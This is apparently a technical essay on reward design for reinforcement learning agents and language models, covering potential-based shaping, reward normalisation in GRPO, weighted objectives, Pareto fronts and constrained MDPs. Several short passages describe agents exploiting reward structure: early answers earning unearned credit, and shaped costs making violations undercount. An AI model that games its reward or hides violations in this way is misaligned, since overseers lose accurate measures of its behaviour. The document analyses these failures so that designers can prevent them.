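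Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this in a trading game whose optimal strategy is known exactly. A broker takes orders from clients and has to trade away the resulting stock. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes, so the payoff contains two competing aims. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come.

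Wong and Campajola used the exact optimal value of every state as their potential, which is the ideal potential that Klassen describes. They met all the conditions of the proof, with no discounting, a fixed start and zero potential at the end. This potential gives very helpful feedback, because the expected reward on each step is zero for the optimal action and falls with the square of the distance from it.

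One experiment compared shaped and unshaped agents in five pairs, with the same starting network and market data within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 (95 per cent confidence interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in three of the five pairs. The experiment therefore found no reliable benefit, though with only five pairs it could have missed a sizeable one. The optimal strategy, which the theorem guarantees shaping will not change, earns 0.13. Unshaped agents in a related set of runs averaged −5.75, so neither group was close to the optimum.

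The networks were capable of performing better, since Wong and Campajola trained one of the same design to copy the optimal actions directly in a simpler version of the game, and it did so quite accurately. The critic was a plausible cause of the shortfall. Its rankings of 120 pairs of nearby actions matched simulated payoffs in 52 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Shaping also made the reward on individual steps about 75 per cent more variable, which may have offset some of its benefit.

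In another test, they multiplied every reward by 100, which does not change the ranking of policies. In this game, it still lowered the payoff for all five starting seeds, by 29 on average. This effect on the trained agents was much larger than that of the potential. When two rewards with the same optimum, such as a shaped and an unshaped one, produce agents with different balances, the difference may come from the algorithm's sensitivity to the size or noise of its rewards. The first thing to try is repeating the runs with more seeds and longer training.

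### When training compares answers to the same prompt

Potential-based shaping has no effect, not even on learning speed, in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developers often use to train language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a total reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each total, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

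Now add shaping with a discount factor of 1 and zero potential at the end of every answer. The shaping rewards telescope as usual, so the total for answer i changes from Rᵢ to

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for the whole group. The group average falls by Φ(s₀) too, and so

R′ᵢ − mean(R′) = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Subtracting the same amount from every total also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the algorithm receives the same numbers it would have received without shaping.

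Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each call to an outside tool costs 0.2, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3:

| Answer | Base total | Shaped total | Shaped or unshaped, minus the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one tool call | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Correct, three tool calls | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, no tool calls | 0 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, one tool call | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

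In this setup, no potential can change how sparingly the model uses its tools. A good potential can't speed up learning either, because the algorithm sums the shaping rewards from all steps before using them. For a potential to be useful, developers have to apply its rewards separately to different parts of an answer or leave some of them out, and either change can stop the rewards from cancelling.

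Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) do both in *TACO*. They train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. The crop sometimes reveals the answer and sometimes misleads a model that already had it right. To measure this, they make the model give a short answer just before it uses the tool and another after it sees the result. Each answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The value of the tool call, Δ, is the second score minus the first.

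They point out that Δ has the form of a potential difference, with the potential equal to the score of the answer the model would give at that point. A complete set of shaping rewards would have three parts, with s₁ as the state before the tool call and s₂ as the state after it:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [0 − Φ(s₂)] = −Φ(s₀)

TACO keeps only the middle part, whose value differs between answers to the same prompt because each answer contains its own reasoning before the tool call. If two answers both end up correct, but one was already correct before the call and the other was wrong, Δ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. The second receives more credit, although its final answer is no better and its early reasoning was worse. Feng and colleagues therefore offer the connection to shaping as an argument for the method's soundness, not as a guarantee that the optimal policy stays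 the same.

Normalisation changes the weight of this signal from group to group. TACO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for Δ separately from the final score, and then gives the two results weights of 0.15 and 1. If one answer out of eight has a Δ of 2 and the rest have 0, that answer's normalised value is 2.65. If four of the eight have a Δ of 2, each of them gets 1. The exchange rate between a useful tool call and a correct final answer therefore depends on how the other answers turned out. (A complete set of shaping rewards would survive this treatment, in the sense that it would still contribute nothing, because all its totals are equal.)

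TACO also withholds credit from parts of an answer that did not affect the outcome. If the model was right before it used the tool and stayed right afterward, the code gets no credit for the correct answer. The reward does not penalize tool use, but responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens (word fragments) during training, while their length barely changed with ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to use its tools only when they help. If so, the method shifted the balance between accuracy and effort, which a complete set of shaping rewards could not have done under GRPO.

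Accuracy also improved, with the full method averaging 72.0 per cent on five of the test sets. Average accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent when every part of the answer received the credit for the final result, and to 67.5 per cent when Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two short answers' scores instead of the difference. With the sum, the model could collect reward by writing its answer down early, and its accuracy during training rose quickly and then stalled below that of ordinary GRPO.

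*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies potentials to single steps. Its agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) or shop in a simulated online store (WebShop), and learn only at the end whether they succeeded. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation. PGPO sets the potential of a situation to the average return, from that point on, of all the attempts that reach it. Each action then earns the potential of the next situation minus the potential of the current one, so a sensible step in a failed attempt can still get credit.

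PGPO next compares actions taken in the same situation s by subtracting the mean of their rewards and dividing by the standard deviation. Those rewards all contain the same −Φ(s), so subtracting the mean removes it. The only shaping term left is γΦ(s′), which depends on the potential of the situation each action led to. In ordinary shaping, −Φ(s) makes the shaping rewards cancel over a run. Without it, the agent keeps the reward for reaching a high-potential situation, because the next step no longer subtracts that potential.

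With a potential such as the −100 in the robot's harmful state, this would act as a real penalty. PGPO avoids the worst of the problem because its potential estimates future success under the base reward. Comparing actions by the success that usually follows them is a reasonable guide to which action is better, so the signal mostly agrees with the base reward. But that depends on accurate estimates, whereas a potential-based reward preserves the optimum with any potential. Zheng and colleagues say that they use the potentials as a training signal without claiming policy invariance.

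Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences. If two actions lead to situations with potentials of 0.8 and 0.2, the normalised values are 1 and −1, the same as for potentials of 0.51 and 0.49. The better action still ranks first in both cases, but a network that has to compromise between them gives a gap of 0.02 the same weight as a gap of 0.6.

PGPO's results depended heavily on the weight given to the potential signal, which the method adds to the step-by-step comparison of returns used in an earlier method, GiGPO. On household tasks in familiar settings, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time with that comparison alone. Adding the potential signal at full weight lowered this to 87.6 per cent, while reducing its weight on tasks that the model already did well raised success to 93.0 per cent. In unfamiliar settings the same model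 reached 88.7 per cent, below the 90.2 per cent of a rival method without potentials. Both simulations score the agents only on how well they complete the task, so the experiments do not show whether the potential signal would also alter a trade-off with harm or effort. A developer who adds it to a reward with several terms should measure each term separately, with and without the signal.

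## Changing the weights of the terms

The most direct way for a designer to get a different balance, and not just faster learning, is to change the weights. For geometric reasons, a small change in the weights often has no effect on the optimal policy, but a slightly larger one can have a very large effect.

### How the weights pick out a policy

Plot each of the robot's policies as a point, with task reward on the horizontal axis and harm on the vertical axis, so that points higher up do less harm. With a task weight of 1 and a harm weight of w, all points with the same weighted return c lie on a straight line:

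task + w × harm = c

Increasing c moves the line outwards without turning it. The optimal policy is the last achievable point the line touches. Changing the weights turns the line, so it may touch a different point last.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that in a finite problem with discounting, the return vectors of all policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Each corner is the return vector of a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. The robot's polytope is a triangle with corners at (9, −1), (8.1, 0) and (0, 0).

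A line moving outwards normally leaves such a shape at a corner. If the line turns a little, it still leaves at the same corner, so the optimum stays the same over a range of weights. When the line is parallel to an edge, the edge's two corners tie with every point between them. If the line turns any further, the optimum jumps to the other corner. Li and colleagues show that neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for a single state. The robot's two routes, for example, differ only in the choice at the start. In a large problem, the corners may be so close together that the balance seems to change smoothly.

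The tie gives a formula for the switching weight. Policies A and B have the same weighted return when

w₂/w₁ = (J₁(A) − J₁(B)) / (J₂(B) − J₂(A))

This weight is A's gain over B in the first component divided by its loss in the second. For the robot, the short route gains 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 of task reward and loses 1 unit of harm avoidance, so the switching weight is 0.9.

Raising one weight can never reduce that term's return at the optimum. Suppose policy A is optimal for the weights w and policy B for the weights v. Then w·J(A) ≥ w·J(B) and v·J(B) ≥ v·J(A). Adding the two inequalities gives

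(v − w)·(J(B) − J(A)) ≥ 0

If v and w differ only in a higher weight on harm avoidance, B must avoid at least as much harm as A. If two trained agents break this rule, at least one of them hasn't reached the optimum for its weights.

### The switch in Deep Sea Treasure

In the submarine problem of Mannion and colleagues, each return vector lists time first and treasure second, with no discounting (γ = 1). The nearest treasure has the return vector (−1, 1) and the richest has (−19, 124). By the formula above, they tie when the treasure weight is 18/123 of the time weight. If the two weights sum to 1, the treasure weight w is then at the threshold of about 0.128.

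At a treasure weight of 0.12, the optimal submarine makes a one-move trip and brings back a treasure worth 1. At 0.13, it travels for 19 moves and brings back a treasure worth 124, and no weight makes an intermediate trip optimal.

In the convex version of the problem, the treasure 14 moves away is worth 116 instead of 50, and it is optimal for any treasure weight w between 0.2 and 0.333. It beats the next nearer treasure on the front, (−13, 112), when w is above 0.2, and the next farther one, (−17, 122), when w is below 0.333.

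### Why a middle course may be out of reach

Suppose the designer of the original version wants the agent to choose the treasure worth 50, which is 14 moves away, as a compromise. That treasure scores higher than the nearest one only if the treasure weight is above 13/62 ≈ 0.21, and higher than the richest one only if the weight is below 5/79 ≈ 0.063, so no weight makes it the best choice.

The same holds for any point in a dent of the front, because the point lies below the straight line between two others. A submarine that goes for the richest treasure with probability 0.72 and for the nearest one otherwise also makes 14 moves on average, but it collects an average of about 90 units of treasure instead of 50. The weighted return of this mixture is an average of the weighted returns of the two trips, so it cannot exceed the better of them. With any positive weights, the point in the dent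 does worse than the mixture and therefore worse than at least one of the two trips. A point exactly on the line could tie with both ends but could never be the only optimum.

The return vectors that are optimal for at least one set of weights are called the "convex coverage set" (Park and Sung, 2025, *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). In Deep Sea Treasure this set contains only two of the ten treasures, so trying more weights does not help find the other eight. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same difficulty in an experiment with 11 weight settings, in which the agents also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which learns a whole set of trade-offs in a single run, found most of the Pareto front.

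The dent disappears and the front is convex if the agent may act at random, since the mixture is better on both counts. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Divide and Conquer*, but point out that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation. The mixed submarine averages 14 moves, but none of its trips takes 14 moves. Weights cannot reliably produce the mixture either, because it is optimal only at the exact switching weight, where it ties with both pure policies. A designer who wants the 14-move trip has to use something other than a weighted sum, such as a hard limit on the length of each trip or a non-linear objective.

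### Scaling all the terms or only one

If the designer multiplies every term by the same positive number, the lines of equal return keep their direction and the optimum stays the same. A learner that stops short of the optimum may still behave differently when the rewards are scaled, as the trading agents did when Wong and Campajola multiplied the agents' rewards by 100. Multiplying only one term changes the direction of the lines, which can move the optimum. If the harm weight is 0.5, multiplying the harm term by 1.6 leaves the robot on the short route, but multiplying it by 2 moves the robot to the long one.

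Multiplying one term can also have no effect, depending on where in the program it happens. Some training methods divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with such a method, rescaling a single reward does not change how the method ranks two answers. If a developer multiplies the raw harm penalty by 10, its standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the division cancels the change. The weight has an effect only if the developer applies it after the division.

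### Units and normalisation as hidden weights

Changing a term's units can have the same effect as changing its weight. Suppose the robot's harm term counts breakages, with a weight of 0.5. A colleague changes the code to record the cost of each breakage in pounds, at £3 apiece, and leaves the weight unchanged. Each breakage now reduces the reward by 1.5 instead of 0.5, so the robot takes the long route. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the total even when its weight is small.

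The weight change caused by normalisation is harder to spot because it depends on the data. Suppose two rewards have equal weights of 1 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1. If the program divides each reward by its standard deviation, the effective weights become 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.1 = 10, a ratio of 1 to 4 instead of the designer's 1 to 1. If the robot's task and harm terms had these standard deviations, a harm weight of 0.5 would act like a weight of 2, above the switching weight of 0.9.

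Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive this rule for GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The sensitivity of the training signal to reward k is

(wₖ/σₖ) × (1 − 1/G − Aₖ²/G)

where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation within the group, G is the number of answers and Aₖ is the answer's normalised reward. The second factor appears because each answer's own reward also shifts the group's mean and deviation. It is close to 1 for typical answers in large groups.

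Adding the rewards first and dividing the total by its deviation keeps the designer's ratio of 1 to 1. However, Ichihara and colleagues prove that the training signal then follows the reward that varies most. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the signal is the reward's deviation divided by the deviation of the total. With deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the total has a deviation of about 0.41, and the two methods compare as follows:

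| | Add, then divide | Divide each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value of one raw unit | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Correlation of each reward with the training signal | 0.97 and 0.24 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

Neither method is neutral, because adding first preserves the exchange rate between the rewards, while dividing first gives them equal influence on learning. In *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains language models on two rewards computed from their own outputs, adding first gave one reward roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as the other.

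The standard deviations also change as the model learns. *SAW* (2026) describes a tool-use task in which the relative spread of the correctness reward fell to almost zero early in training, while the format reward kept varying. If a length reward is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and eight answers in a group of 16 are too long, each of those eight has a normalised value of −1. If only one is too long, its value is about −3.9. Separate normalisation therefore penalises a rare violation more heavily than a common one, even when the weights stay the same.

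### When equal weights favour readability

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The two rewards had the same weight, but the readability scores varied more. Training a Llama model with the summed reward raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English in place of difficult Japanese words and earned a readability score of 0.99.

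When each reward was normalised separately, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A separate language model, acting as judge, chose these translations over the untrained model's in 69 per cent of comparisons, compared with 36 per cent for the model trained on the sum. The hidden weight did not always make the translations worse. For the two other models in the Japanese test, the judge chose even the sum-trained translations over the untrained model's more often than not, though separate normalisation still scored higher for both.

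### Four weights on answer length

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, directly varied the weight on a length reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length weight, which they set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They compared ordinary GRPO on the summed reward with their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately and then rescales the combined signal across the whole batch.

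They also tried a conditional length reward, which the model receives only if its answer is both correct and short. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on five test sets, followed by the percentage of answers over the length limit. Before training, the model scored 68.0 per cent and exceeded the limit in 54.2 per cent of answers.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
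|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |

With the ordinary length reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the balance. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learns it first, whatever the weight. When they trained a smaller model, both methods reached the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped.

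The trade-off between the rewards suggests a further reason. Suppose that on a given problem the model is right with probability p if it keeps to the limit and q if it reasons for longer. If w is the weight on the length reward, the average summed reward is p + w for a short answer and q for a long one. Longer reasoning therefore gives a higher average reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than w. That is impossible at a weight of 1, and even a weight of 0.25 requires a gain of more than 25 percentage points. If few problems allow such a gain, the optimal balance stays nearly the same across the range that Liu and colleagues tested.

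Under the conditional reward, a short answer instead earns (1 + w)p, so the comparison depends on the ratio of q to p. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, the long answer earns 0.3, which is more than the short answer earns at a weight of 0.25 (0.25) but less than it earns at a weight of 1 (0.4). This fits the right-hand half of the table, where each reduction in the weight led to more long answers. But the conditional reward is a new term that gives nothing for a short wrong answer, so the difference between the two halves of the table is not an effect of weights alone.

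GDPO produced fewer long answers than GRPO at all four weights, with either length reward. Its accuracy was higher in most of these settings and equal or nearly equal in the rest. The lower rate of long answers is consistent with separate normalisation penalising rare violations more heavily.

### A conflicting result

Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of combining an accuracy reward and a length reward, all with equal weights. The table gives average accuracy on five maths test sets, followed by the percentage of answers within the length limit:

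| Training signal | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 39.9 / 77.8 | 52.6 / 63.5 |
| Add, then divide | 39.0 / 96.4 | 46.3 / 98.7 |
| Divide each, then add | 38.8 / 96.2 | 45.4 / 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 / 99.9 | 47.5 / 99.9 |

Adding the length reward lowered the larger model's accuracy by about 6 points and brought 35 per cent more of its answers within the limit. Whether adding or dividing came first made little difference. With GDPO, the model lost most of its accuracy, although Liu and colleagues had found GDPO better than GRPO.

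GDPO differs from the method in the row above mainly in its final rescaling across the batch. That step multiplies the whole signal by one number, so it does not change the ratio of the weights. The collapse therefore looks like a training failure rather than a different trade-off, though the comparison does not establish the cause. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same step made training more stable.

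DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' method, multiplies each normalised reward by its deviation, which cancels the earlier division. For answers to the same prompt, it therefore uses the designer's original exchange rate, as "add, then divide" does. The two methods differ only in how strongly each prompt affects the model. DVAO's better scores on both terms thus seem to come from better learning. *CorrGRPO* (2026) similarly keeps the total reward and changes only the number that divides it.

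### Choosing weights and checking the outcome

A designer who knows how much of one term is worth giving up for another can start from the switching weight. If avoiding a unit of harm is worth one extra move, the robot's harm weight has to be above 0.9. Often nobody can specify this trade-off in advance, so designers try several weights and look at the results. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how Pinterest does this for its recommendations. The system learns a separate value estimate for each of two objectives and combines them at run time using a single adjustable number. Engineers measure the outcome at many settings of that number, and the people responsible for the product choose among the measured trade-offs.

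Trying evenly spaced weights wastes training runs, because many of the weights select the same policy. Li and colleagues describe optimistic linear support, a method that instead tries the weights where a new policy could improve most on those already found. In Deep Sea Treasure, one run with a very low treasure weight and one with a very high weight find the two extreme treasures. The two policies score equally at a treasure weight of 0.128, so the designer trains the agent once more at that weight. If the agent finds nothing better, no other policy is uniquely optimal at any weight between the first two. In the convex version, this third run would find the treasure worth 86, eight moves away, and the designer could then repeat the test between that treasure and each of the extremes.

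Some methods adjust the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that one such method reached its best trade-offs in 6.1 fewer training steps on average. With these methods, the designer has to record the weights at the end of training as well as at the start, since the agent's final policy reflects a reward that changed during training.

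With any method, the designer has to measure each term separately, in its original units and without its weight, on several training runs. The designer can then check the results against the rule that a higher weight cannot reduce its own term. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for five pairs of weights on accuracy and sparing use of tools. As the accuracy weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the average number of tool calls per maths problem rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Accuracy rose from 71.5 to 80.0 per cent at a weight of 0.6, then fell to 78.7 per cent at 0.8. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the designer would have no reason to choose 0.8, because it gave lower accuracy than 0.6 with more tool calls.

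A much larger violation appears in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained language models to write formal descriptions of processes. A Llama model trained with a reward that put 60 per cent of its weight on correct syntax had a syntax score of 0.662, against 0.926 with the comparison reward. A designer looking only at the weights would have expected the syntax to improve. Instead, the model had settled into producing similar outputs whatever the input, and most of them broke the rules.

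## Replacing a penalty with a constraint

A designer may know how much harm is acceptable without knowing how much task reward is worth giving up to avoid it. With a weighted sum, the designer then has to try different weights until the measured harm reaches the acceptable level. The designer can instead set that level as a constraint and let training find the weight.

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It takes harm out of the reward and treats it as a separate cost. If J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π, the problem is to

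maximise J_task(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the constraint budget. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose the two-route robot may do at most 0.2 units of harm per run on average. The short route does 1 unit, which is over the budget. The long route does none and has a task return of 8.1. If the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, it does p units of harm, and its task return is

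9p + 8.1(1 − p) = 8.1 + 0.9p

The return grows with p, so the robot should use the whole budget. With p = 0.2, it earns 8.28. Ending some runs immediately would not help, because that does no less harm than the long route and earns nothing.

### How the budget sets the weight

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so in practice they turn the budget back into a weight. They use the Lagrangian, which charges a price λ, zero or more, for each unit of cost over the budget:

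L(π, λ) = J_task(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the task return. Whatever the value of λ, the highest L of any policy is therefore an upper bound on what a policy within the budget can earn. For the robot's two routes, L is

Short route: 9 − λ(1 − 0.2) = 9 − 0.8λ

Long route: 8.1 − λ(0 − 0.2) = 8.1 + 0.2λ

As λ rises, the first value falls and the second rises. They meet at λ = 0.9, the robot's switching weight, where both equal 8.28. No policy within the budget can earn more than this, and the mixture earns exactly this much, so the mixture is optimal. The multiplier is 0.9. It also gives the value of a larger budget: raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the task return by 0.09.

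The product λd is the same for every policy. For a fixed λ, maximising L is therefore the same as maximising J_task − λJ_C, a weighted sum with a harm weight of λ. The algorithm trains the policy on this sum for a while, measures the cost and adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. λ rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. With a budget of 1 or more, λ would fall to zero, because the short route would already satisfy the constraint.

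If η = 0.1 and λ has reached 0.89, the optimal robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.8, so λ rises to 0.97. The robot now takes the long route and stays 0.2 below the budget, so the next four updates lower λ to 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, and the cycle starts again. The robot takes the short route in one round out of five, so its harm averages 0.2 over the cycle. But whenever training stops, the final robot either always takes the short route or always takes the long one. To get the mixture, the designer has to save policies from the whole cycle and choose one at random for each run.

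A softmax robot can maintain the mixture of routes by itself, because it already chooses its actions at random. Its multiplier settles at a different value. With β = 10, for example, the robot takes the short route 20 per cent of the time when λ is about 1.04.

A fixed weight and a fixed budget respond differently to changes in the robot's surroundings. The table compares a harm weight of 1 with a budget of 0.2:

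| Situation | Weight of 1: harm, task return | Budget of 0.2: harm, task return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes | 0, 8.1 | 0.2, 8.28 | 0.9 |
| Long route takes one more move | 1, 9 | 0.2, 7.63 | 1.71 |
| Long route blocked | 1, 9 | 0.2, 1.8 | 9 |

In the last row, the budgeted robot takes the short route in a fifth of its runs and gives up immediately in the rest. This is the right behavior if the limit is firm. If the designer chose 0.2 because it seemed easy to meet, a fixed weight would have been better.

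### Why the best policy may choose at random

With a single reward and no constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal. A budget can rule out that policy, and the best remaining return vector can then lie partway along an edge of the achievable set, where only a mixture of policies can reach it. A robot that isn't allowed to randomize has to take the long route, which earns 8.1, while the mixture earns 8.28.

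The budget determines which mixture of the two routes to use, which a fixed penalty does not do. Even at the switching weight of 0.9, every mixture is equally good under the penalty, including one that does five times as much harm as the budget allows.

The difference is much larger in Deep Sea Treasure. Suppose each move costs 1, without discounting, and the submarine may make at most 14 moves per trip on average. The best single destination within the limit is the treasure worth 50, but mixing the two extreme policies again does better. If the submarine goes for the richest treasure with probability p, it makes 1 + 18p moves on average. The budget therefore sets p at 13/18, and the average treasure is

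1 + 123 × 13/18 ≈ 89.8

The multiplier is 123/18, or about 6.8 units of treasure per move.

This comparison assumes that the 14-move limit applies to the average over many trips. The mixed submarine exceeds 14 moves on 72 per cent of its trips. If the submarine has fuel for only 14 moves, the limit has to apply to every trip, and the treasure worth 50 is the right choice. A constraint can express that limit, but the Lagrangian method cannot find this treasure, because no weighted sum selects it. Training would instead swing between one-move and 19-move trips.

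Röpke and colleagues prove that constraints can nevertheless recover the whole front. Their algorithm sets a minimum for every objective and uses a solver to find the policy with the largest sum of returns that meets all of them. Whether or not the solver finds a policy, the result rules out part of the remaining space. In their Deep Sea Treasure experiments, two of three versions found the complete front in all five runs, while two weight-based methods missed solutions. Those versions used a non-linear score instead of a constraint solver, so the experiments support the search procedure more than any way of enforcing a limit.

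Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem harder to solve. When the designer knows all the transition probabilities, an algorithm can find the best randomized policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the problem's size. Finding the best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

An agent can sometimes use memory instead of randomness. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, an agent can either collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and either action returns it to the same state. With γ = 0.9, always collecting earns (30, 0) and always delivering earns (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (15.8, 14.2). The robot could take the short route on every fifth run if it kept count between runs.

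### Shaping the task reward

A designer can still use a potential to speed up learning under a constraint. Shaping the task reward lowers every policy's task return by Φ(s₀) and doesn't change its cost, so the same policies stay within the budget and the same one is best among them. With a potential of 5 at the start and zero elsewhere, the short route's task return is 4 and the long route's is 3.1. The mixture with p = 0.2 has a task return of 3.28, still the highest the budget allows, and the multiplier is still 0.9.

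Berducci and Grosu state this result for their hierarchical potential and derive it from Ng and colleagues' theorem. That theorem shows that shaping preserves optimal policies, but the best policy within a budget is usually not optimal for the task reward alone. The robot's mixture, for example, earns 8.28, while the short route earns 9. The proof therefore requires the stronger fact that shaping preserves the differences in return between all policies, which follows from the telescoping argument.

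### Shaping the cost

Costs are often as sparse as rewards. An agent may learn that it has broken a rule only at the moment of the violation, so a designer may want to add a potential Φ_C to the cost, with higher values nearer to danger. Telescoping then gives

J′_C(π) = J_C(π) − Φ_C(s₀)

In a weighted sum this shift would be harmless, because it is the same for every policy. A constraint, however, compares the cost with a fixed number. Requiring J′_C(π) ≤ d is the same as requiring

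J_C(π) ≤ d + Φ_C(s₀)

If Φ_C is 0.3 at the start and zero elsewhere, the short route's cost falls from 1 to 0.7 and the long route's from 0 to −0.3. A robot that takes the short route with probability p then has a shaped cost of p − 0.3. If the designer leaves the budget at 0.2, the robot can raise p to 0.5. Its task return rises from 8.28 to 8.55, but it does two and a half times as much harm as the designer intended to allow. To keep the original limit, the designer has to lower the budget by 0.3, to −0.1.

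A potential with the opposite sign tightens the constraint. With Φ_C(start) = −0.3, even the long route has a shaped cost of 0.3, so no policy meets the budget of 0.2. The multiplier then rises at every update, until the task reward hardly affects training.

So a potential can change the balance, but only by changing the limit. Changing d directly would have had the same result without hiding the change in the shaping code. Checking the multiplier would not reveal the mistake, because it is 0.9 whether d is 0.2 or 0.5.

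In the Lagrangian method, the error enters when the algorithm updates λ, because only that step compares the cost with d. When the algorithm trains the policy with λ fixed, the potential adds the same amount, λΦ_C(s₀), to every policy's total, so it cannot affect which policy is best. A program can therefore train the policy on the shaped cost and update λ with the unshaped cost, so that the budget keeps its original meaning. This also avoids calculating a correction, which would require averaging Φ_C over the starting states when runs start in different states.

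Budgets that count violations without discounting need the same separation. If the shaping uses γ and the run ends at zero potential, the undiscounted shaping costs add up to

−Φ_C(s₀) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the potentials of the states visited in between)

The second part depends on the policy, and it lowers the recorded violation count when the agent stays near danger. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 500 moves in states with a potential of 0.8 lowers its count by 4. It could commit 29 violations and still appear to stay within a budget of 25.

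### Early experiments with rules written as automata

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shaped costs in this way for rules about sequences of actions. One rule forbids "dithering", which means moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. A finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, tracks how much of a forbidden sequence the agent has completed. The agent incurs a cost when it completes the sequence.

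Their potential depends on the automaton's state q and on how soon a violation usually follows it:

Φ_C(q) = (1/2)^(expected moves until a violation / baseline)

The baseline is the number of moves in a run divided by the violation budget, so a run of 1,000 moves with a budget of 25 violations has a baseline of 40. A state that usually leads to a violation within 10 moves has a potential of 0.84, and one that is typically 200 moves away from a violation has a potential of 0.03. The program estimates these distances from the agent's runs and updates them between runs.

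With this potential, the shift in the budget would depend on the agent's behaviour. A careless agent breaks rules sooner, which raises the potential at the start and so loosens the limit. The shift cannot exceed the scale of the added shaping, because the potential is never above 1. At a scale of 1, the shift hardly matters for a budget of 25 violations, but it could far exceed a budget of 0.01.

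Quint and colleagues compared shaped and unshaped costs in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Shaping raised the return for a given cost only when the penalty was small, a setting in which both return and cost were high. This may be because a large penalty makes violations rare, so the potential is close to zero almost everywhere and gives the agent little guidance.

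They also varied the size of a fixed penalty for dithering, using shaped costs, on a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah:

| Penalty | Reward per run | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,459 | 81 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 17 |

Violations fall as the penalty rises, as expected. But the reward first rises by more than 70 per cent, so the unpenalised agent had not found its best policy. The smaller penalties evidently helped the agent learn to run. A designer who wanted at most 50 violations would have to search for a penalty between 10 and 100, and the multiplier update is meant to do that search during training.

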